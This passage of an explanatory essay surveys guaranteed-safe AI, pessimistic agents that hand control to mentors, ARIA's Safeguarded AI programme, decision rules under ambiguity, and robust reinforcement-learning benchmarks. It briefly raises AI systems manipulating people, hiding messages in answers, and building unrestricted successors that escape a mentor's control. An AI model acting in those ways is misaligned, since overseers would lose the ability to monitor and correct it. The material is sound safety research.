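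Ammann applies the same idea to viruses. Predicting how ill a virus would make someone might require simulating the whole body. To show that the virus can't infect anyone, she argues, it is enough to check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair lets the virus into a cell, the virus is harmless whatever the rest of the body does. She notes that this test would also reject some helpful gene therapies, which is a price of robustness in the usual sense. Zac Hatfield-Dodds doubts that anyone could carry out such plans. In a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he compares the advances in biology they would require to a thousand years of progress, partly because they would involve quantum chemistry.

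The second step assumes an open-ended world. Ammann quotes the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, who says that proving safety in an open world would require a perfect measure of our own uncertainty, which is impossible. She mostly accepts this limitation and proposes guarantees for narrower domains that scientists understand well, such as electricity grids and supply chains. She doesn't recommend the approach for chatbots or for tasks that depend on what particular individuals do. The delivery robot is a borderline case because its safety depends partly on each pedestrian it meets. Narrowing the domain shrinks the set of plausible models, but the operator loses the value of all the work outside that domain.

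There are two replies to the third step. One is to drop models whose posterior probability is too low. This works for dangers that the data can disprove, but it leaves many invented dangers of untried actions. The other is to guard only against catastrophes, so that a model in which the parcel arrives late no longer blocks anything. This helps a lot if every model has to follow known physics, because no physical mechanism leads from crossing a car park to thousands of deaths. It helps much less if the set contains every short computer program, because a program in which the town burns down when the robot crosses is about as short as one in which the bridge collapses.

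The fourth step assumes that doing nothing is safe. But a large enough set of models will include one that predicts a disaster from inaction, so requiring safety in every model rules out every option. A limit on added harm avoids this problem if there is a safe default action. Cohen and Hutter's agent asks for help instead.

### Handing control to a mentor

Cohen and Hutter's agent follows the worst-case policy for a set of plausible models that together hold more than a fraction β of its posterior probability. When in doubt, it lets a mentor choose the next action. For the delivery robot, the mentor could be a driver at the depot with a remote control.

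At each step the agent compares two numbers, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Y is the certified value of its own best policy. X is a guess at what the mentor would earn. To get X, the agent draws one world model at random from its posterior. It also draws one model of the mentor's behaviour from a second posterior, which it learns from the mentor's past actions. It then calculates how well that behaviour would do in that world. The agent hands over control if

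X > Y + Z, or if Y = 0

where Z is a positive random number that it draws afresh each time.

Suppose Z is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. The robot can certify a value of 0.5 by going the long way round. The models it draws predict that the driver would cross the new footbridge safely and earn 0.8. The robot hands control to the driver if Z is below 0.3, which happens 15 percent of the time. If it keeps drawing similar models, the driver gets control after about seven steps on average. The driver's crossing provides an observation that the cautious robot would never have made by itself, and Bayes' rule then eliminates the model in which the bridge collapses under the first robot.

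The condition Y = 0 covers the case where every policy earns nothing in at least one plausible model. The agent then has no basis for choosing, so it always hands over. Cohen and Hutter assume that the rewards the agent actually receives never fall below some small positive amount, which ensures that this case arises only a finite number of times.

In the long run, they prove, the agent's policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's, and the probability of handing over shrinks to zero. Their safety theorem concerns any event E that a program can recognise within a set amount of computing time. The probability that the agent never causes E before it has a precedent is at least

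1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

Here w is the prior probability of the true model, and c is the probability of one particular false model divided by that of the true one. The false model is a copy of the real world in which all rewards stop forever once E happens. Until then, both models make the same predictions, so no data can change c. While the false model is in the set, any policy that immediately causes E has a certified value of zero, so the agent chooses another policy or hands over to the mentor.

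In one such false model, the footbridge collapses under the first robot. The groundless fears in the paralysis argument are therefore the same models that keep the agent safe, so a designer who removed them all would also remove that protection.

The theorem requires a lot of pessimism. If the true model has a prior of 10 percent and the false one is a thousand times less likely, 95 percent confidence requires a β of 0.999995. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while first, so that the true model starts with a higher probability. Raising that probability to 90 percent lowers the required β only to about 0.99996.

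Because E can be any event, the agent also leaves harmless and useful novelties to the mentor. It can still do better than the mentor by choosing more carefully among familiar actions. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action that earns 1 and one that earns 0.5. The agent learns to take the better action more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

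Cohen and Hutter conclude that pessimism doesn't have to make an agent useless. That is true in the long run, but their theorems don't limit how long the agent takes to match its mentor or how often it asks for help before then. They also found no practical algorithm except for very simple sets of models.

### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, simplify the agent and quantify its performance. Their agent maximizes the ordinary posterior average instead of looking for the worst model in a set, and its caution comes from its prior. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the prior includes worlds in which they fall as low as −L, where L is a large number that the designer chooses. After a long run of good rewards, the agent believes that anything new could lower its rewards much more than raise them.

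Suppose the robot's usual routes have a value of 0.9 on this scale, and a new route could raise that to 1 at most. If the new route has a probability q of bringing a reward of −L at every later step, its value is at most

1 − (L + 1) × q

With L = 999, the robot rejects the route when q is above one in 10,000. Raising L makes the robot reject routes over less likely dangers, much as lowering the cutoff α does for a guardrail.

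The agent hands control to a mentor for safety when it expects its best policy to have a value of −1 or lower. With L = 999, it does so if it sees at least a 0.2 percent chance of permanent disaster whatever it does. It also hands over control at random to learn from the mentors' actions. At step t, the probability of a random handover is 1/t^(1/3), and a randomly chosen mentor then takes control for ln(t) / (6(1 − γ)) steps.

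Random handovers slowly become less frequent. At γ = 0.99, that schedule leaves mentors in control about 70 percent of the time around the millionth step and about 26 percent around the billionth. Ebtekar and Cohen use the schedule to prove a theorem, and a practical system might need far less help from mentors.

Their capability theorem compares the agent with its best mentor, excluding mentors it almost never selects. The number of steps at which the agent's prospects are clearly worse than that mentor's grows roughly as T^(2/3), where T is the total number of steps, so the share of such steps shrinks to zero as T grows.

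The safety theorem depends on how hard an event is to describe. Let K be the length, in binary digits, of the shortest program that can tell from the agent's history whether the event E has just happened. If

L ≥ 2^(K + C)

the agent never causes E until a mentor has done so. C is a constant that doesn't depend on the event.

The requirement is exponential because the prior halves a model's probability for every extra binary digit. A model that copies the real world until E happens and then gives −L forever needs about K more digits than the true model, plus a constant. When E first happens, the agent assigns permanent disaster a probability of at least about 2^(−K), up to a constant factor. To bring the average down to −1, L has to offset that small probability, so the required L doubles with each extra digit. Unlike Cohen and Hutter's bound, this one doesn't weaken as the true world becomes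 more complicated.

### What each extra bit costs

A larger L also raises the limit on how often the agent needs help. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the expected number of steps at which it hands over for safety is at most

L × ln(1/w) / (1 − γ)

where w is again the prior probability of the true model.

The agent can expect a value of −1 only if it gives negative rewards a probability of at least 1/L, averaged over the discounted future. But real rewards are never negative. Whenever the agent gives probability a to a negative next reward, the reward it observes raises the logarithm of the true model's posterior by at least a on average. That logarithm starts at ln(w) and can't rise above zero, so these mistaken probabilities add up to at most ln(1/w). If each false alarm adds at least 1/L to that sum, there can be at most L × ln(1/w) of them. Dangers further in the future take longer to disprove,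 which multiplies the bound by 1/(1 − γ).

For L = 1,000, γ = 0.99 and a true model of 100 binary digits, the limit is about 6.9 million steps. Protecting against events that take one more digit to describe doubles the limit.

The bound on lost performance grows faster. Ebtekar and Cohen sum the squared gaps between the agent's value and the best mentor's. Their bound on this sum includes one term that grows as L³ but not with time, and another equal to 6(L + 1)² × T^(2/3). Since no gap can be larger than 1, the sum over T steps can't exceed T anyway, so the bound is uninformative until T is larger than 216 × (L + 1)⁶, which is 216 million steps even for L = 9.

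The table shows how these quantities grow, for large L, when the designer wants to exclude more complicated events.

| | One more binary digit | Ten more binary digits |
|---|---|---|
| Required L | × 2 | × 1,024 |
| Limit on safety handovers | × 2 | × 1,024 |
| Regret term that grows as L³ | × 8 | × 1 billion |
| Steps before the capability bound can be informative | × 64 | × 10¹⁸ |

The last three rows are upper bounds, so the real losses could be far smaller. Nobody can run the agent to find out, because it uses a prior over all computable worlds, which no computer can calculate with exactly. An approximation might need much less help, but the theorems wouldn't automatically apply to it.

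There is also a cost that is more than an upper bound. The safety theorem extends to the number of times that something has happened before. The agent can cause E for the nth time only if

n × (log₂(n + 1))² > L / 2^(K + C)

Suppose the designer sets L just high enough to exclude events of 30 binary digits. The mentors then have to do anything describable in 20 digits at least 37 times before the agent may do it by itself. For a 10-digit event, the minimum is about 6,500 times. A high L therefore requires many demonstrations of simple, harmless actions. Since nobody knows C exactly, a careful designer would probably set L high.

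Excluding realistic dangers may still be impractical. A program of 1,000 binary digits is as long as 125 characters of plain text, and excluding events of that complexity requires an L of more than 300 digits. A program that detects from camera images whether someone is hurt would probably be much longer. The theorem seems more useful for events that are simple to detect in the agent's own records, such as sending a forbidden command.

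Ebtekar and Cohen concede that their agent doesn't distinguish good novelties from bad ones, so it avoids some harmless actions. It also can't achieve anything that requires more skill than any mentor has. They suggest using more adventurous mentors if formal verification can show that those mentors are safe. The mentors also have to stay safe in situations that the agent has created, which is a stronger requirement than behaving well when they work alone. The agent might also build a successor without the same restrictions, and a mentor that takes over from the original agent may be unable to stop the successor.

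### Is guaranteed safe AI practical?

Dalrymple and colleagues intend their framework for highly autonomous AI systems and for safety-critical uses. Critics doubt that useful guarantees are possible in these cases. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that physics, chemistry and biology lack anything like a complete set of symbolic rules from which to prove things. Even with such rules, he adds, proofs would require accurate data about the starting conditions.

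In passages that Ammann quotes, Dickson points out that the guarantee for the Perseverance Mars lander covered only its software, not the landing or even a short circuit in the onboard computer. He also expects any guarantees about the physical world to last only for short periods.

Ammann replies that a short guarantee can be enough if the system has a reliable backup. In the design she describes, an advanced controller runs the system and a simpler, more conservative one stands by. The verifier checks only that, over the next few steps, the system stays in a condition from which the backup could bring it to safety, so it doesn't have to prove that the advanced controller is safe forever. For the delivery robot, the backup might brake and pull over to the kerb. If the verifier finds that the robot will soon be going too fast to stop on ice, the backup takes over before that happens.

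This is a good answer to the objection about time. It should also reduce the performance lost to robustness, since uncertainty does less harm over a few steps than over a long task. But the backup has to work in every plausible model, and stopping is not a safe backup for a robot halfway across a motorway.

Ammann also relies on the framework's monitors, which switch to the backup if the model turns out to be wrong. A reader commenting on Ammann's post calls it "risible" to claim that useful, sound approximations of the world are feasible, and adds that monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless if the guarantee were real. The second objection seems too strong, because the guarantee applies only if the model is right, and the monitor checks whether it is. However, the system's safety then also depends on the monitor detecting errors in time, which the original proof doesn't cover.

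People are harder to model than roads, and Ammann says that the framework is for AI systems that might be able to manipulate whoever talks to them. In another comment on the post, a reader asks how anyone could build a sound approximation of human psychology. Ammann's post suggests avoiding the problem by accepting an answer only with a proof that it is both correct and the only correct one. The AI system can then only give that answer or decline, so it has almost no room to hide a message. The reader anticipates this reply and asks what fraction of economically valuable work would qualify. That fraction largely determines how much useful work the approach rules out. Writing a letter would not qualify, but planning an electricity network might if the rules single out one best plan.

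### Who would adopt it?

Even a workable guarantee could fail commercially. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of using AI to write verified software but calls it uncompetitive as a replacement for generally capable AI. If one developer gives up performance for robustness and its rivals don't, customers may choose the rivals. Ammann replies that developers can reuse a world model and a safety specification for many AI systems, which spreads the cost of building them.

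Max Tegmark, another co-author of the framework paper, proposes to change the competition by law. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, he argues that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, as it is illegal to sell a drug without them. Every developer in the country would then have to provide the bounds, though developers abroad might not.

The two sides also disagree about how much AI will help. Formal verification has always taken a lot of expert labour, and few engineers use it. Steve Omohundro, also a co-author of the framework paper, replied to Dickson in a comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that past adoption is a poor guide. He expects AI systems to become much better at mathematics and attackers to become much more powerful. Dickson expects AI to help with proofs, but he thinks modelling and specification are harder.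 He argues that if those tasks require a superintelligent AI, the help will come too late.

Safeguarded AI, the best-funded test of these ideas described here, has changed course. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is backing the £59 million programme, which Dalrymple launched and Ammann now directs. According to Ammann's programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the original aim was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. Success was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeepers", which check its outputs before they take effect.

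In November 2025, ARIA stopped selecting a team to receive £18 million to develop the machine learning for this system. Dalrymple explained in an interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that frontier models had advanced faster than he expected, so many of the capabilities he needed would probably arrive without ARIA's money. The programme moved the £18 million to tools that help AI agents and people write models, specifications and proofs. It also dropped a planned call to fund applications to physical systems and made cybersecurity its main focus.

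Ammann's second reason for the change is that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page also reports that events disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. The original plan was to demonstrate a safer alternative to open-ended chat access.

The change of course counts against the hope that developers would adopt gatekeepers voluntarily, but it provides little evidence about whether gatekeepers would work. ARIA didn't report that a physical application had failed or become too cautious to use. Its first-phase projects continue, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains whose team has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry. The new thesis also keeps part of the original approach, since one of its example specifications is an upper limit on the probability of harm relative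 to doing nothing.

Cybersecurity is an easier place to start because the world model can be much smaller. A program follows exact rules, so a proof about it needs assumptions about the hardware and the attacker but not about pedestrians or weather. An earlier US programme, HACMS, showed that this can work. According to Ammann, verified components such as the seL4 microkernel (the core of an operating system) withstood testers' sustained attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. The main drawback was the labour of writing the proofs, which has grown steeply with system size.

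ARIA now wants to find out how far AI can reduce that labour. Its *Safeguarded AI* funding call invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will try to break each system. The programme is due to end in late 2027. The results should show how much work verified software takes when AI does much of the proving, but they will provide little evidence about what it takes to provide guarantees for a robot on a street.

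## Do other decision rules cost less than planning for the worst case?

An operator can also lower the price of robustness by changing the rule for making decisions when several models are plausible. Economists have debated for decades whether a sensible person would follow the worst-case rule, and have proposed several less pessimistic ones.

### The case for the worst case

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) argued that many reasonable people deliberately make choices that no set of probabilities can explain. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986), a working paper published in a journal in 1989, starts from one of his examples. Two urns hold 100 balls each. Urn A has 50 black balls and 50 red ones, and nobody knows how many balls in urn B are black. A person chooses an urn and a colour, and wins $100 if the next ball drawn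 from that urn is that colour. People typically don't mind which colour they bet on, but prefer to bet on urn A.

No probability of drawing black from urn B fits these choices. If it were below 50 percent, red would be above 50 percent, and a bet on red from urn B would beat any bet on urn A. Economists call unknown odds like urn B's "ambiguity". The worst-case rule explains the choices. If urn B could hold anywhere from 30 to 70 black balls, a bet on either colour is worth $30 on average in the worst case, compared with $50 for urn A.

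Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the rule from six conditions on a person's preferences. They call an option an "act", which specifies a result for each possible state of the world. A mixture of two acts uses a coin flip, possibly weighted, to decide which act applies.

1. Weak order: she can rank any two acts, and if she ranks f above g and g above h, she ranks f above h.
2. Certainty independence: she prefers f to g exactly when she prefers a mixture of f with some sure result to the same mixture of g with that result.
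3. Continuity: if she prefers f to g and g to h, then some mixture of f and h is better than g and another is worse.
4. Monotonicity: if f gives at least as good a result as g in every state, she likes f at least as much as g.
5. Uncertainty aversion: if she likes f and g equally, she likes any mixture of them at least as much as either.
6. Non-degeneracy: she is not indifferent between all acts.

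They prove that someone meets the first five conditions exactly when she ranks acts by their lowest average utility over some set of probability distributions. If she also meets the sixth, only one such set is closed and convex. Economists call this ranking rule maxmin expected utility.

The proof scores each act by the utility of the sure result that the decision maker likes as much as the act. The second condition implies that doubling every utility doubles the score, and that adding the same amount of utility in every state raises the score by that amount. The fifth implies that a mixture of acts scores at least the average of its parts' scores. Any score with these properties is the minimum of a set of linear functions. Each function gives the act's average utility under some probability distribution, so the score is the act's average utility under the worst distribution in the set.

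Ordinary expected utility needs a stronger version of the second condition, in which f and g can be mixed with any act. Under that version, a mixture of two equally good acts can never be better than either. But someone who tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on in urn B has a 50 percent chance of winning, regardless of what the urn contains. So the worst-case rule values the coin toss at $50 and a bet on either colour at $30.

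The theorem supports the form of the rule but doesn't determine how large the set should be. A person whose set contains only one distribution also meets all six conditions, and she maximizes ordinary expected utility. Gilboa and Schmeidler also note that if the set contains the possible distributions in a statistical problem, their conditions lead to Abraham Wald's minimax rule. In 1950, Wald considered that rule reasonable when prior probabilities are missing or unknown.

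Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, suggest that people who make Ellsberg's choices are misapplying a good habit. In ordinary life, someone who offers a bet on an urn with unknown contents may have rigged it, so it is wise to refuse. In an experiment where nobody can rig the urn, the same caution is a mistake. This seems a plausible explanation of why people avoid urn B, but it doesn't tell someone with no good evidence which single probability to use.

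### Sets of models and sets of posteriors

A common objection to the worst-case rule is that it ignores how plausible each model is. In the example of the two delivery routes, the new route earns 10 points on firm ground, 8 on rough ground and −20 on soft ground, while the known route always earns 6. The rule scores the new route at −20 whether soft ground has a probability of 2 percent or one in a billion, as long as soft ground stays in the plausible set. The rule would still reject the new route if it earned 1,000 points on firm ground.

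Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem doesn't require this. Their set contains probability distributions over states, so if we treat each world model as a state, it is a set of posteriors over world models. Suppose the operator thinks the probability of soft ground is between 1 and 5 percent, and keeps rough ground at 8 percent. The new route's lowest average is then 8.34 points, well above 6. She can meet all six conditions and still take the new route if she is sure the probability of soft ground is below 12.8 percent.

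The objection therefore applies to a planner who lets any single model rule out a policy, which is the same as allowing any posterior over the models in the set. Several of the milder rules work by allowing fewer posteriors.

### Plans that reverse themselves

Other objections concern decisions that unfold over time. Al-Najjar and Weinstein use an urn with 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow in unknown proportions. One ticket pays 10 points if the ball drawn is black or yellow, and another pays 10 if it is red or yellow. Before anyone chooses a ticket, an announcer may say whether the ball is yellow.

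| Lowest average value | Black or yellow | Red or yellow |
|---|---|---|
| Before the announcement | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| After hearing that the ball is not yellow | 3.3 | 0 |

Beforehand, "red or yellow" is better because it covers exactly 80 balls, while "black or yellow" may cover only 40. Once yellow is out, the first ticket wins only on black, which has a probability of at least a third. The second wins only on red, and there may be no red balls. The worst-case rule therefore recommends one ticket in advance and the other after the news. (If the ball is yellow, both tickets win.)

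Someone who doesn't foresee this can lose points without gaining anything. Suppose she can have "black or yellow" for free, or pay a small fee to choose her ticket after the announcement. She pays, because she plans to choose "red or yellow". If the ball isn't yellow, she changes her mind and takes "black or yellow". Whatever the colour, she ends up with the same winnings as the free ticket would have given her, minus the fee.

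Someone who does foresee the reversal would rather not hear the announcement. Choosing without it gives her a worst-case value of 6.7 instead of 3.3, so she would give up as much as 3.3 points to avoid free information. This would be like the delivery robot switching off a working thermometer.

### Ways to keep a plan

*Recursive Multiple-Priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2002) gives conditions under which these reversals disappear. The set of distributions has to be rectangular, as it does for the robust Bellman equation, and the person has to update each distribution by Bayes' rule. In the urn example, a rectangular set pairs every plausible probability of "not yellow" with every plausible split between black and red.

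Making the set rectangular leads the person to choose a ticket with a lower guaranteed value. The smallest rectangular set containing the original lets the probability of black range from one ninth to 1, although it is known to be one third. In this larger set, "red or yellow" is worth 0 from the start and "black or yellow" is worth 3.3. She now sticks to her plan, but only because she never chooses "red or yellow", which would have guaranteed her 6.7.

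Epstein and Schneider find the same change of ranking in a similar urn and accept that consistency is problematic there. They consider consistency natural when people form beliefs one step at a time, as with a quantity that goes up or down by one at each step, where the chance of going up is somewhere in a fixed interval. They also distinguish the set of models someone thinks possible from the larger set she plans with. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that whether a set is rectangular depends on what the announcer reveals. The original urn set is rectangular if the news is about black but not if it is about yellow, and they think a theory of rational choice should handle both cases.

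Another solution is to change how people update. Al-Najjar and Weinstein describe a proposal by Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff in which a person discards any distributions that would make her abandon her plan. They object with a case in which she first decides whether to pay 3 points so that yellow pays 10 instead of nothing. If the ball isn't yellow, she then bets on black or red. Her best plan is to pay and bet on red, which is worth at least 3.7. If the price were above 3.3, her best plan would be to keep her points and bet on black. So if the ball isn't yellow, her bet depends on whether she has already spent the points, even though having spent them no longer affects her chances.

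In his 2009 reply, *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi argues that anyone who accepts Ellsberg's choices faces a trade-off. No theory can fully do all three of these things: allow every attitude to ambiguity, ignore whatever is no longer possible, and keep people to their plans. He denies that refusing the announcement shows a dislike of information. If the person could bind herself to a plan in advance, free information could never hurt her, because she could plan to ignore it. She refuses the announcement because she can't bind herself, and not hearing it is her only way to keep to her plan.

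This reply seems strong for machines, because an operator can choose a complete policy at the start and install it. The policy keeps its guarantee over the original set as long as nobody replans. But a robot that recalculates its plan after every observation can reverse itself like the person with the tickets. The complete policy can also be too hard to compute when the set isn't rectangular.

Other rules for ambiguity have similar problems. *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model* (Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko, 2022) finds that a popular alternative to the worst-case rule needs a condition much like rectangularity to keep people to their plans. *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes* (Marinacci, Principi and Stanca, 2023) shows that under recursive evaluation, in which the value of a plan today depends on its value tomorrow, aversion to ambiguity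 can't grow or shrink as someone becomes better off. Of the rules compared here, only the posterior average avoids the problem altogether.

### Milder rules

The known route scores 6 under each of the next five rules, so the new route wins if it scores more.

Leonid Hurwicz's rule mixes the worst and best models:

α × [lowest value] + (1 − α) × [highest value]

Here α is the weight on pessimism. The new route scores 10 − 30α, which is above 6 if α is below about 0.13. That is very optimistic. If urn B could hold any mixture of colours, someone with α = 0.13 would value a bet on it at $87 and prefer it to urn A. Hurwicz's rule also doesn't use the posterior, so the objection about plausibility still applies.

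With ε-contamination, the planner trusts the posterior except for a share ε, which Nature can assign to any model:

(1 − ε) × [posterior average] + ε × [lowest value]

The posterior average of the new route is 9.24, so it scores 9.24 − 29.24ε and wins if ε is below about 0.11.

Conditional value at risk is the average over the worst part of the posterior. For the worst 10 percent, we take all of the soft ground (2 percent) and all of the rough ground (8 percent):

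(0.02 × −20 + 0.08 × 8) / 0.10 = 2.4

The planner therefore rejects the new route. The worst 20 percent also includes some firm ground, which raises the score to 6.2, so the planner accepts the route. The planner's decision changes at 19 percent.

Both ε-contamination and conditional value at risk are worst-case rules over a set of posteriors, so they satisfy Gilboa and Schmeidler's conditions. For conditional value at risk over the worst share t, the set contains every posterior that gives no model more than 1/t times its original probability. When t is 10 percent, the worst posterior in the set raises soft ground from 2 to 20 percent and rough ground from 8 to 80 percent, which again gives 2.4.

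The percentile criterion, which Erick Delage and Shie Mannor applied to Markov decision processes in 2010, looks for the highest value that a policy reaches with enough posterior probability:

choose π and y to maximize y, subject to P( V(π, M) ≥ y ) ≥ 1 − η

If the permitted share of failures, η, is 5 percent, the new route scores 8, because it earns at least 8 with 98 percent probability. It is the best choice under this criterion whenever η is at least 2 percent. The score would still be 8 if soft ground meant a loss of 20,000 points instead of 20, whereas conditional value at risk would fall sharply. The certified value over any set containing 95 percent of the posterior can't be higher than the 5th-percentile score, so planning for the worst case in such a set is a cautious way to approximate this criterion.

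Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent's approach lets Nature choose any posterior but charges for implausible ones. Al-Najjar and Weinstein describe the general idea as a game in which Nature has to pay the decision maker for its choice. With a charge based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the score is

min over posteriors Q of [ average value under Q + θ × divergence of Q from P ]

A high θ makes distortions expensive and brings the score close to the posterior average, while a low θ brings it close to the worst case. Nature's best choice multiplies each model's probability by exp(−V/θ) and rescales the results to total 1. Substituting this choice gives

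−θ × ln( sum over M of P(M) × exp(−V(π, M)/θ) )

The new route is preferred if θ is above about 9. At that value, Nature raises the probability of soft ground from 2 to 36 percent.

Smooth ambiguity aversion, which Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji proposed in 2005, has no opponent. The planner passes each model's value through a curve φ that flattens out at high values, then averages:

sum over M of P(M) × φ( V(π, M) )

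The curve is steeper at low values, so a loss under one model lowers a policy's score by more than an equal gain under another raises it. If φ(v) is −exp(−v/θ), this rule ranks policies exactly as Hansen and Sargent's penalty does, so the new route again scores higher only if θ is above about 9.

Minimax regret means choosing the policy with the lowest maximum regret across the models. A policy's regret under a model is again its shortfall from the best policy for that model. The highest regret is 4 points for the known route and 26 for the new one, so a planner who must pick one route chooses the known one. A planner who can randomize does better by taking the new route with probability q. Her average regret is 4(1 − q) on firm ground and 26q on soft ground. These are equal when q = 4/30, or about 13 percent, which lowers her highest average regret to about 3.5 points.

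Adding a third route can change how this rule ranks the other two, even when the rule rejects the third. Suppose the operator learns of a third route that earns 33 points on firm ground, nothing on rough ground and −2,000 on soft ground. The known route's regret on firm ground rises to 27, while the new route's highest regret stays at 26. A planner that doesn't randomize now switches from the known route to the new one, although neither route's payoffs have changed.

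### Less protection for a lower price

These rules can cost less than planning for the worst case. With a loose enough setting, all of them except minimax regret choose the new route, which lowers the best-estimate price from 4 points to zero. Minimax regret with randomization lowers it only to 3.5. But in each case the operator gives up her guarantee of 6 points. On soft ground she loses 20, or earns an average of 2.5 if she randomizes.

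Suppose the operator applies each rule to the probability of harm and requires the score to be at most d. The last column gives the highest probability of harm this allows in a model with posterior probability p.

| Rule | When the new route wins | Harm permitted in a model |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Never | d |
| Hurwicz | α below 0.13 | d/α |
| ε-contamination | ε below 0.11 | d/ε |
| Conditional value at risk | Worst 19 percent or more | d × t/p, or d if p is at least t |
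| Percentile | η of 2 percent or more | No limit if p is at most η, otherwise d |
| Kullback-Leibler penalty | θ above 9 | d + θ × ln(1/p) |
| Minimax regret | 13 percent of the time | d + the least harm possible in that model |
| Posterior average | Always | d/p |

Only the worst-case rule keeps harm below d in every plausible model. On the hill, ice has a posterior probability of 2 percent and makes the robot slip on 30 percent of crossings. With a limit of 5 percent, the posterior average allows any slip rate on ice, since 5 percent divided by 0.02 is more than 100 percent. The percentile criterion with η at 5 percent also allows any slip rate on ice. Conditional value at risk over the worst 10 percent allows at most 25 percent, and a penalty with θ at 1 percentage point allows about 9 percent, so both rule out the hill.

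The penalty permits only slightly more harm under a model as that model becomes less likely. If ice were a thousand times less probable, the penalty would permit only another 7 percentage points of harm, while conditional value at risk would permit any amount. This makes the penalty attractive for guarding against severe but improbable dangers. However, the operator has to choose θ, and a low value lets far-fetched models rule out actions again.

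The operator can instead filter the policies first, as with a safety limit that applies only to harm, and then use a milder rule to choose among those that pass. Savochkin studies such a filter in *Mistake Aversion and a Theory of Robust Decision Making*. The decision maker discards any option that can't guarantee a set level of utility, relative to a default, under every plausible probability distribution. Suppose the known route is the default and the operator accepts a loss of up to 10 points against it in any model. The new route earns 26 points less on soft ground, so she discards it. She takes the known route and, if the ground is firm, gives up the same 4 points as before.

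## What have experiments with learned agents measured?

We could work out the delivery robot's losses exactly because its world has only a few states. A walking robot or a language model learns its behaviour from experience, and nobody can compute the best policy for it under any model. Researchers instead train one agent normally and another with some protection against a wrong model, then test both in altered worlds. The difference in scores only roughly measures the price of robustness, since neither agent is likely to have found the best policy of its kind.

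### Simulated robots in altered worlds

The broadest comparison here covers 14 robust and six standard methods of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy from the rewards it receives. In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained each method five times per task, then froze the policies and ran each one for 20 episodes in every altered world. The simulated tasks are walking, handling objects, navigating and driving. The 220 alterations change things like gravity, friction and motor strength, and they fall into four levels of severity. For the walking robots, the mildest level changes a parameter by 10 percent and the strongest by 40 percent. A score of 0 usually matches a random policy and 100 a skilled one.

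On average, the robust methods scored 10.3 points higher than the standard ones at the mildest level of change and 5.1 points higher at the strongest. Both groups did worse as the changes grew. The robust methods' lead shrank, whereas we would expect it to grow if robust training mainly traded ordinary performance for protection. Much of the lead therefore probably has another cause, possibly that the two groups use different underlying learning methods, some of which are stronger than others.

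A fairer comparison sets each robust method against the same method without the robust part, which is possible for ten of the 14.

| How the robust method works | Methods | Average gain | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns by acting, with false observations or rewritten experience | 3 | +5.5 | 2.8 to 8.3 |
| Learns by acting, in varied or hostile physical worlds | 2 | +6.6 | 3.8 to 9.6 |
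| Learns from old records, with false observations | 1 | +3.8 | 0.8 to 6.4 |
| Learns from old records, some of them rewritten | 1 | −0.1 | −2.7 to 2.1 |
| Learns from old records and futures generated by a model | 3 | +2.5 | −0.3 to 4.9 |

Three of the five types clearly gained and none clearly lost. However, two of the three methods in the first row trained for about 5 million steps, while the standard method trained for 2 million. One of the two also stores up to 100 past steps, which lets it estimate how its sensors are wrong. Robustness may therefore account for only part of the gain.

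All 220 conditions alter the world, so we can't tell from these averages how often robust training raises or lowers the score in the unaltered world. The mildest level of alteration is the closest to that case, and the averages there show no sign of a large loss.

Some of the protection carries over to changes the agent didn't train for. One method varies the physical parameters of the walking robots by up to 10 percent during training. In a separate test on a one-legged hopping robot, this method scored highest among those that learn by acting, under both physical changes and delays, although its training included no delays. A method trained against false observations also did best when something interfered with the robot's actions. But Chen, Hu and colleagues conclude that a method's intended purpose doesn't reliably predict where it will do best.

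Protection was much weaker when several conditions changed at once. Chen, Hu and colleagues tested their strongest method that learns by acting and their strongest that learns from records under combined changes in mass, friction, motor strength, timing and other factors. The ranges are plausible because they came from earlier projects that prepared real robots. On both tasks, both methods scored less than half of what they had scored without the changes.

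Another test suggests that the size of a change can be a poor predictor of the damage it does. A robot model that works from camera images kept 95 percent of its score under the largest change in gravity, but only a third under the strongest blur. The blur altered the images about a seventh as much as a brightness change that did almost no harm. If a designer measured the radius of a plausible set by the change in the image, a set large enough to cover the blur would therefore also include harmless changes in brightness.

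### Learning under a safety limit

An agent can do well at its task while breaking a safety limit. Chen, Hu and colleagues also had a simulated arm open a drawer while keeping a measure of strain on its joints within a limit. They trained each method three times and tested it under 14 changes outside the training range. Two methods opened the drawer in about 99.6 percent of attempts. One had trained in varied worlds without the strain limit, and it exceeded the limit every time. The other, SPiDR, adds a penalty for harm where its predictions disagree. It stayed within the limit in 84 percent of attempts, so the penalty did not guarantee safety. Training with the limit did not reduce the success rate here, presumably because the arm can open a drawer just as well without straining its joints.

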